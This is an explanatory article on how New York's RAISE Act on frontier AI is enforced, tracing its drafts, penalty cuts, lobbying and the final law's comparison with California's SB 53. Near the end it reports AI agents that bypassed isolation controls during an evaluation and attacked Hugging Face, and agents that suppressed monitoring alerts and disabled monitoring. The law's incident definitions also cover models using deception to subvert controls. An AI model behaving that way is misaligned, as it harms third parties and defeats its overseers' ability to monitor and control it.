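# How New York's RAISE Act is enforced, and how its penalties were reduced

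## The first draft and the bill passed in June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can sue companies that fail to do so. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost two years after Bores introduced the first version.

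The sponsors meant the bill to cover a handful of firms. On the day it passed, Gounardes said it would apply to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies likely to be covered (*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025).

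A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a lawbreaker to pay, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Declaratory relief, which the bills offer alongside injunctions, is a ruling on what the law requires, with no order attached. A private right of action lets individuals or companies, and not only the state, sue over a breach of the law. A chapter amendment is a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the agreement that the legislature will soon pass a second bill changing it.

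The law in force differs from the bill the two houses passed because of chapter amendments. These are changes that a governor and the legislature agree on before the governor signs a bill, and that the legislature passes afterward. According to MultiState, no formal rule makes the legislature keep its side of such an agreement, but no legislature has broken one, and Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) records that she signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 with chapter amendments agreed. The follow-up bill that the New York State Legislature took up in January 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

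The earlier versions provided for broader enforcement than the final law, with the large exception that neither the March draft nor the June bill gave the general public a right to sue. The March draft tied its penalties to what a developer had spent on computing, and it let employees go to court and receive money.

### The March draft

Bores introduced the first draft on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the same text in the Senate on 27 March. They started from SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. In the memo that accompanied the draft, Bores wrote that "labs need to do four things": have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) adds a fifth requirement, not deploying unsafe models, which was in the text but not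 in Bores's list.

Most of these duties were in section 1421, and they applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, or a smaller model trained on the output of such a model. Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Once a year it had to hire an outside auditor and publish the auditor's report. It had to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident within 72 hours.

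A developer also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

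Section 1423 of the first print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let the Attorney General sue developers that broke these rules. The civil penalty could be up to 5% of the developer's total compute cost for a first violation and up to 15% for any later one. That total covered all the developer's frontier models, including those not involved in the violation, so each new model raised the maximum penalty. The draft priced the computing at average US market rates for cloud services at the start of training, so a company that trained on its own chips would have counted roughly what a renter would have paid.

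The developer supplied the cost figure that set its own maximum penalty, so it had an interest in keeping that figure low. Section 1421 required it to send the Attorney General an updated total with each yearly audit report, and the penalty clause used the cost "as reported". There was some protection against abuse, because a knowingly false statement in the required documents was itself a violation and the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section. But the draft had no fallback for calculating the 5% cap if a developer broke the law before it had reported any figure.

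Violations of the employee section carried a separate penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The Attorney General would bring the case, and the employee who had suffered the retaliation would receive the money. This penalty was small compared with the others. A large developer had by definition spent over $100 million, so its maximum penalty for a first violation of section 1421 should always have been above $5 million. For both kinds of violation, the Attorney General could also seek an injunction or a declaration.

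Two more clauses dealt with developers that might try to avoid paying. One voided any contract term that waived liability under the act, made it harder to enforce, or shifted it onto someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A company could not, for example, have used its terms of service to make customers cover its RAISE Act penalties. The other clause required courts to look past corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, but only if the affiliates had taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the resulting structure would obstruct recovering penalties or damages or obtaining an injunction. A subsidiary set up for ordinary business reasons would not have met that test.

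### The employee's own route to court

Section 1422 was the only section of the draft that let anyone other than the Attorney General go to court. It barred large developers and their contractors from stopping employees from disclosing information to the company or the Attorney General, and from retaliating against those who did. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The protection applied even if the developer had complied with the law. The section also protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

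An employee harmed by a violation of the section could petition a court for "temporary or preliminary injunctive relief", meaning orders that preserve a situation while a dispute goes on. An engineer dismissed by a lab for writing to the Attorney General might have asked for reinstatement in the meantime, and one forbidden to speak might have asked a judge to lift the ban. Neither could have used the section to sue for lost wages. The $10,000 and any permanent injunction under the act depended on the Attorney General choosing to bring a case.

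This private remedy was narrow and available only to people inside the industry. The draft neither created a private right of action for anyone else nor ruled one out. A New York court can sometimes infer such a right when a statute leaves the question open, though it is less inclined to when the legislature has already named a public enforcer. A member of the public who wanted to sue over a missing safety protocol would have had an argument, but probably not a strong one.

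### What the June bill kept and dropped

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. In this version, the B print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), enforcement takes up one short section, now numbered 1422. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity, and could ask for injunctive or declaratory relief. The 2026 rewrite cut the two maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The B print dropped the annual outside audit, the clauses on contracts and affiliates, and the employee section, which had contained the $10,000 remedy and the petition for an injunction.

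The June bill also added a sentence to the March draft stating that nothing in the article establishes a private right of action associated with violations of the article. Would-be plaintiffs lost little in practice, because the sentence only ruled out an argument for an implied right that was already weak. It did not affect suits under other laws, since the June bill kept the March wording that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence if ordinary negligence law allowed it.

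Another new clause preserved a developer's freedom to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm or violation, but it did not make that argument more likely to succeed. A change to the definition of critical harm probably mattered more. Under the March draft, a developer was responsible for harm caused by a person misusing its model if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the June bill, those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or mitigate the misuse through better design, security or safety protocols. For harm caused by a model acting on its own, the June bill replaced "limited" human intervention with "no meaningful" human intervention.

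The narrower definition determined the scope of the bill's strongest duty, whose wording had not changed since March. The bill still barred a large developer from deploying any frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could therefore have sued over a deployment itself, not only over missing or false documents, before anyone was harmed, and an injunction could have taken the model out of use. A judge, not the developer, would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. MultiState's June analysis describes the ban as covering models that the developer "determines" would create such a risk, but the bill's text has no such qualifier. "Deploy" also covered the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a lab could not have avoided the ban simply by keeping a model in-house.

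Violations would have been hard to prove. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and without the audit the Attorney General no longer had a yearly outside assessment to work from. The state would have had to rely on the protocol, which it could see on request with only the redactions that federal law required, along with incident reports and any evidence a lawsuit might produce. The protocol had also become harder to check. The March draft required it to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, while the June bill required only that it enable the developer or a third party to comply with the article.

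The June bill requires that third parties be able to replicate a developer's tests from its records, but it doesn't require developers to hire a third party to audit them. Some accounts get this wrong, including McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, which lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements.

### Percentages against fixed caps

The move from percentages to fixed sums greatly reduced the maximum penalties for the largest developers. For a developer that had reported $1 billion of compute, the March caps would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, five times the June figures. At $5 billion of compute, they would have been $250 million and $750 million, twenty-five times the June figures.

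The two versions set the same caps for a developer with $200 million of compute, since 5% of that is $10 million and 15% is $30 million. A developer that had only just passed the $100 million threshold would have faced caps of about $5 million and $15 million under the March version, and $10 million and $30 million under the June version. The change therefore lowered the caps for developers that had spent more than $200 million on frontier training and raised them for those that had spent between $100 million and $200 million.

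The fixed caps also did not rise with a developer's spending, whereas under the March formula, doubling total spending on training doubled the maximum penalty. Under the June bill, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 1% of compute spending for a developer that had spent $1 billion, and 0.2% for one that had spent $5 billion.

These figures are all maximums, so a court could have ordered less. Neither version has a rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that ran a model for a month without a published protocol would have committed one violation or thirty. Because the higher cap applied to each violation after the first, the count could have mattered more for a long-running breach than the choice between a percentage and a fixed sum.

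### When each change came in

The legislature amended the bill in two steps. The Senate printed an intermediate version, S6953-A, on 3 June and the final B version on 9 June, three days before the vote, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a public tracker's log of the bill. The intermediate version shows which changes were made in each step.

| Provision | March draft | S6953-A, 3 June | June bill, 9 June |
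|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for first / later violations | 5% / 15% of compute cost | $10m / $30m | $10m / $30m, by severity |
| Yearly report of compute cost | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee section, with $10,000 remedy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clauses on contracts and affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clause denying private suits | No | No | Yes |
| Clause on blaming others | No | No | Yes |
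| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first changes were the fixed caps and the removal of compute-cost reporting. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) records that the Assembly had printed its own A version on 16 May, so both changes may predate 3 June. The other listed changes all came in the last six days.

The New York State Legislature slightly strengthened the employee section in the 3 June print, which would have required developers to inform staff of their rights within ninety days and again on hiring. The March draft had required only a posted notice. Days later, the B print removed the section entirely. The last revision also restored some of the Attorney General's role in incident reporting. The 3 June print had sent incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and let the Attorney General request them, while the June bill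 sent them directly to both offices.

MultiState quotes Bores as explaining that the employee section was dropped because his office believed "most (if not all)" of the conduct it covered already fell under the New York Labor Law. That explanation doesn't establish whether the remedies were the same. The section and the Labor Law may not have protected all the same people either, since the March draft borrowed the Labor Law's definition of an employee and added contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers.

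There is less evidence about the audit. MultiState reports concerns about its cost and effectiveness for developers, without attributing them to either sponsor, and notes that a California working group on frontier AI recommended third-party audits in its final report, released days after the vote. Bores defended the bill as it then stood by arguing that it asked little of the companies. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a report from the privacy professionals' association, referring to safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. Neither remark explains the switch to fixed caps or the clause on private suits, and the prints of the bill give no reasons.

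## Lobbying and the governor's amendments, June 2025 to March 2026

The June bill did not reach Governor Hochul until December, so its opponents had almost six months to ask for a veto or changes. Trade groups and venture capital firms led the public campaign. Some wanted to leave the regulation of frontier models to federal law, while others wanted New York to copy SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Hochul first proposed a near copy of SB 53, then restored part of what it would have cut from the bill.

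### What the opponents objected to

Opposition began before the vote. In a letter of May 2025, eight organizations, including the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked legislators to target specific misuse of AI and enforce existing laws against it, instead of regulating the underlying models in advance. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces the letter.

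Five days after the bill passed, Hedger (2025) set out NetChoice's legal case against it to Hochul in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. Hedger argued that the bill blamed developers for what malicious users did, as if a carmaker were held responsible for a speeding driver. The argument overstated the bill's reach, because the June text covered only misuse that the developer could have foreseen and prevented or mitigated. Hedger's complaint about vague wording was better founded, since the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk.

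Hedger also argued that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Hedger cited a 2024 federal appeals ruling on a California law, but that court's rulings do not bind courts in New York. The objection also applies to the final law, which still requires developers to publish such descriptions.

The AI Alliance argued in its *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025) that the duty to prevent misuse would work as a "de facto ban" on large open-source releases in New York, because developers cannot control what others build with models that anyone can download and modify. The group expected that start-ups relying on free models would then have to pay for closed ones or use older ones. It also called the computing threshold a bad proxy for risk, because smaller and more efficient models already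 competed with the largest. The final law dropped the deployment ban but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Much of the campaign was about start-ups, although the bill would not have applied to a start-up unless it spent over $100 million on training. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, told legislators in a memo that the RAISE Act and other AI bills went "far beyond targeted oversight", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress called the bill an "eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups. The AI Alliance argued, more plausibly, that start-ups would suffer indirectly by losing the models they build on.

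The sponsors answered that companies had not kept their 2023 safety commitments to the White House. Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies were skipping the right checks and releasing models without public safety documents, and that government should set "a basic floor of safety". The same article lists labor groups, investors, some start-ups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters, and cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), parents urged Hochul to sign the bill and compared the industry's resistance with earlier fights over social media.

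### Objections to the state's enforcement powers

Anthropic also criticized the bill. In June its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". He also wrote that the state might sue over a flaw in a safety plan without giving the company a chance to fix it, and that minor technical violations could lead to fines of several million dollars. He expected the 72-hour reporting deadline to produce a large number of unnecessary reports.

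Bores replied that the bill applied only to very well-funded companies and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Bores added that New York's financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and argued that a right to fix violations before any penalty would leave the Attorney General with little real power. The June bill did tie penalties to severity, which supported Bores's point about fines. But it had no lower cap for small violations, so companies had to trust the Attorney General and the courts to keep penalties proportionate.

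Other critics said that the bill gave the state's executive too much power. Dayen, writing in *The American Prospect*, quotes an advertisement claiming that the bill "hands AI to state regulators". The claim was exaggerated, because the Attorney General would have had to go to court to impose a penalty. But the Attorney General would have chosen which risks to challenge as unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable", a difficulty that many laws share. The sponsors argued that the state should have this role because companies under commercial pressure have a strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety.

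The later amendments shifted executive power more than they reduced it. They ended the Attorney General's authority to sue over an unreasonably risky deployment, but created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules.

### What the campaign cost

Transformer found in state disclosure records that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The contracts covered lobbying in Albany and across the state, so some of the money may have gone toward lobbying on other bills. The network's Google advertisements against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. It also spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, some of which attacked the act.

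Other firms also spent money on lobbying, though the published figures do not show how much went toward this bill. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that two California venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, backed a lobbying drive for a veto. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Anthropic registered to lobby in the state for the first time in July 2025. The sponsors' own announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), put Big Tech's lobbying in the "millions", far more than the American Innovators Network's known spending.

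### Hochul's rewrite

In the second week of December, Hochul sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill with the entire text crossed out and replaced by language that followed SB 53 almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this in the AI newsletter Transformer, citing two people who had reviewed the document. Reporters at City & State (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025) and Bloomberg Government (*NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025) saw the proposed changes themselves.

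The draft dropped the deployment ban and replaced the threshold of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in yearly revenue. The new threshold would have exempted from the main duties any laboratory that spent heavily on training but earned little. Transformer gives AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. The draft also left out the June bill's rule on knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output. The sponsors had included that rule partly to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek.

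Under the draft, developers would usually have had 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. They would have had to report only harm that had already happened, whereas the June bill also covered evidence of increased risk. Lapowsky observed that SB 53 already bound the same large companies, so copying it would mainly have let New York's Attorney General punish them too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

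The reports that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million cap accurately describe this draft. Lapowsky and Dayen both reported the figure from people who had reviewed the draft, and SB 53 has the same cap, so a near-verbatim copy would have included it. The cap was "flat" because the same maximum applied to first and later violations, though a court could still have ordered less. It is less clear that Hochul had a settled view on the number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) repeats a report that she "preferred" it, but the figure may just have been copied with the rest of California's text.

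### The bargain

The draft initially led to deadlock. Legislators received it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and City & State's sources thought a veto was likely unless Hochul changed her position. She had ten days to act, not counting Sundays, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Reports differed on whether that period began on Monday 8 or Tuesday 9 December, so some gave the deadline as the 19th and others as the 20th. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the two sides reached a deal on Friday 19 December, the day of the signing.

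The final law kept Hochul's draft as its base, with several changes that legislators had won:

| Provision | June bill | Hochul's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first / later violations | $10m / $30m | $1m / $1m | $1m / $3m |
| Main test of company size | Over $100m in computing costs | Over $500m in yearly revenue | Over $500m in yearly revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
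| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol | General approach | How the developer "handles" risks, "in detail" |
| New oversight office | No | None reported | Yes |

Hochul got the penalty she wanted for first violations, and legislators restored the June bill's rule that later violations could carry up to three times that penalty.

Legislators did better on reporting. The 72-hour reporting period can start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it is certain. The June bill went further and also covered events that only increased the risk of critical harm. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, the new wording on safety plans was also a gain because developers must explain how they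 handle risks, not just how they approach them.

Gounardes told the magazine that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". The San Francisco Public Press compared the 455-line amendment with SB 53 and found that the two laws had nearly the same regulatory effect. Both can be right, because New York's additions could make its law the stricter of two very similar ones.

Companies and trade groups welcomed the result. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support at the signing, saying that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination "a big step in the right direction", in a statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The companies were supporting a law close to SB 53, so their support does not show that either would have accepted the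 June bill.

### The signing and the second bill

On 19 December, Hochul signed the June bill with its $10 million and $30 million caps unchanged. The lower figures in that day's news came from the agreement to amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the message that accompanied her signature, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as "clarifications", although they replaced the whole article.

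The message also included a promise of a provision that would let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. The reporting section of S8828, the bill that carried out the agreement, contains no such provision, although it lets developers file amended reports as they learn more.

Bores introduced the Assembly version, A9449, on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, on 8 January. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, records a 19–0 vote in the Senate Rules Committee on 20 January and a 58–1 vote in the full Senate on 28 January. The Assembly substituted S8828 for its own version and passed it on 11 March. The bill went to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott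 and White, 2026) gives the same signing date.

The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March. S8828, as the New York State Senate printed it, moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until eight days after the original date. The June bill and its higher caps therefore seem to have been formally in force for just over a week. This probably made no practical difference, because both houses had already passed the replacement.

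### Industry influence and the campaign against Bores

Fox News reported that Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite. Some evidence fits his account. Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, had publicly asked for a law closer to California's, and Hochul then proposed one. According to Dayen, Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had also recently held fundraisers for her.

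This doesn't prove that lobbying or donations changed Hochul's mind. Bores had also held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her, and her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions". Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June bill's language to SB 53's, so the draft went further than the group had asked. If Hochul had acted only on Tech:NYC's wishes, she would presumably have kept that language.

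The other suspected influence was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund it. It planned to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and its first named target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its first advertisements against him appeared the same week Hochul sent out her draft. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. This is plausible, since she also faced reelection in 2026, but it is a guess based on the timing.

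By June 2026 Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million opposing Bores. Its advertisements had been running for less than two weeks when Hochul signed the June 2025 bill, so most of that money probably came too late to affect the negotiations. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Four other super PACs spent about $6.5 million supporting him or attacking his rivals, so the result alone doesn't show how much the campaign against him mattered.

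## What the Attorney General can penalise under the final law

The final law gives the Attorney General power to seek penalties in a single section, 1427 of the General Business Law, which applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

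Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the section lists no factors for judging severity and sets no minimum. It also gives developers no chance to fix a violation before a suit, which was one of Anthropic's complaints about the June bill.

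### The four grounds for a suit

The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the act requires. The most important of these documents is the frontier AI framework, in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten topics that the framework must cover "in detail", including the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally.

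The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the oversight office, it must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office can require more documents by rule, and failing to produce one would probably also count as a violation.

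The word "compliant" means that a developer could publish a framework and still break the law, for example by leaving out cybersecurity. A court would find it harder to decide whether a short passage on cybersecurity was detailed enough. Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the redacted material for five years. The June bill would have let the Attorney General see a nearly complete safety protocol on request. The final law has no such clause, so the Attorney General would have to get the redacted passages through an investigation or a lawsuit.

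The Attorney General can also penalise false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large developer may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. The rule isn't confined to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break it. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeated a safety claim without checking it might meet the first condition but not the second. The exception covers only statements, so good faith does not excuse a missing document or a late report, though it might make the violation less severe.

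The Attorney General can also sue a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires. The developer usually has 72 hours to report the incident to the oversight office. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A late report would presumably be a violation, since the duty includes the deadline.

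The last ground is a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. It is the only ground that covers how a company tests, secures and releases its models. If a company promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release and then skips it, the Attorney General can sue without proving that the test would have found anything.

But the law prescribes only the topics the framework must cover and lets the developer decide what level of safety to promise. The developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. California's SB 53 gives developers the same discretion. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which the company denied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that complying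 with SB 53 meant having to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Because New York requires detail, a vague plan is riskier for the company, but a detailed plan can still be weak.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The final law defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying out), that results in death or bodily injury;
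- harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a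 person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These definitions leave out some events that most people would probably call serious. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would be a critical safety incident only if it led to an injury, a death or catastrophic harm.

It is harder to say whether the state could have penalised OpenAI for its cyberattack of July 2026. About 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, the attack would not have met the injury tests, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the state would have had to rely on the deception test. The agents had bypassed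 controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state would have had to show that they used deception against OpenAI, that the evaluation wasn't designed to elicit it, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A later disclosure fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even so, OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had used deception and whether the catastrophic risk had increased.

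### Gaps in the penalty clause

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to all of them. But section 1427 sets no penalty for smaller developers, so one that concealed a fatal loss of control would face no penalty under that section. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory that first passed $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

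Unlike the March draft and the June bill, the enacted section doesn't mention injunctions. Gluck's comparison, based on the Assembly's version of January 2026, lists injunctive and declaratory relief among the Attorney General's remedies, but the enacted section provides for neither. By itself, the section lets the state fine a developer for not having a framework, but doesn't let it ask a judge to order the developer to write one.

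Section 1427 does not penalise a developer simply for releasing a dangerous model. A developer could publish an assessment showing a high risk of catastrophe and still release the model without penalty under that section, provided that its framework allowed the release and its documents were complete and honest. If the framework ruled out releases at that level of risk, the Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to follow it.

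The law also doesn't define "first" and "subsequent" violations, and its wording allows two readings. The Attorney General could argue that any violation after the first carries the $3 million cap, even when both are part of the same lawsuit. A developer could argue that the higher cap applies only to companies that a court has already penalized.

Like the earlier versions, the final law has no rule for counting a violation that continues for months. Its penalty section and SB 53's both mention only severity, although Fortune described SB 53's penalties as depending on the "severity and duration" of noncompliance. The final law does let the oversight office charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration. A developer could argue that the legislature wrote daily penalties where it wanted them, so a missing framework is one violation however long it stays missing. The Attorney General would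 do better to count separate failures, such as each model released without a transparency report or each missed quarterly summary.

The caps are small for companies of this size. Every large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million fine less than 0.6%. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the shares would be 0.01% and 0.03%. A single fine would therefore be a weak deterrent. A developer could well worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the internal documents it might bring out.

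### The comparison with SB 53

California's penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has the same four grounds in almost the same words. It sets a flat cap of $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties. Like New York's, it applies only to large frontier developers and bases the amount on the severity of the violation.

California and New York differ more in their reporting deadlines than in their penalties. California allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours. But both require a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes.

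California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. According to Gluck, it bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they report. New York's law has no equivalent. This could make breaches of a framework harder to find, since employees are the people most likely to know about a skipped test.

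Suppose that a large developer discovers a critical safety incident that poses no imminent danger, reports it to both states on day 10, and has also broken its own framework. In New York the report is a week late, so there are two violations. If the second counts as "subsequent", the maximum is $1 million plus $3 million, or $4 million. In California the report is on time, which leaves only the broken framework and a maximum of $1 million. The outcome changes with the date of the report:

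| Report filed | New York's maximum | California's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | $1m | $1m |
| Day 10 | $4m | $1m |
| Day 20 | $4m | $2m |

These figures assume the developer had no earlier violations and the framework breach counts as one violation. If New York's courts reserved the $3 million cap for developers with an earlier penalty, the state's maximum on days 10 and 20 would fall to $2 million. New York would then be stricter than California only about the deadline, at least for a first lawsuit.

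### Powers under other laws

New York's Attorney General may be able to use older powers to fill some of the gaps. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue a business that engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and seek an injunction, restitution and damages. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), New York's highest court held that the Attorney General could obtain a permanent injunction under that section by showing a reasonable likelihood of continuing violations, without proving irreparable harm. The court also allowed the state to seek the profits from the wrongdoing.

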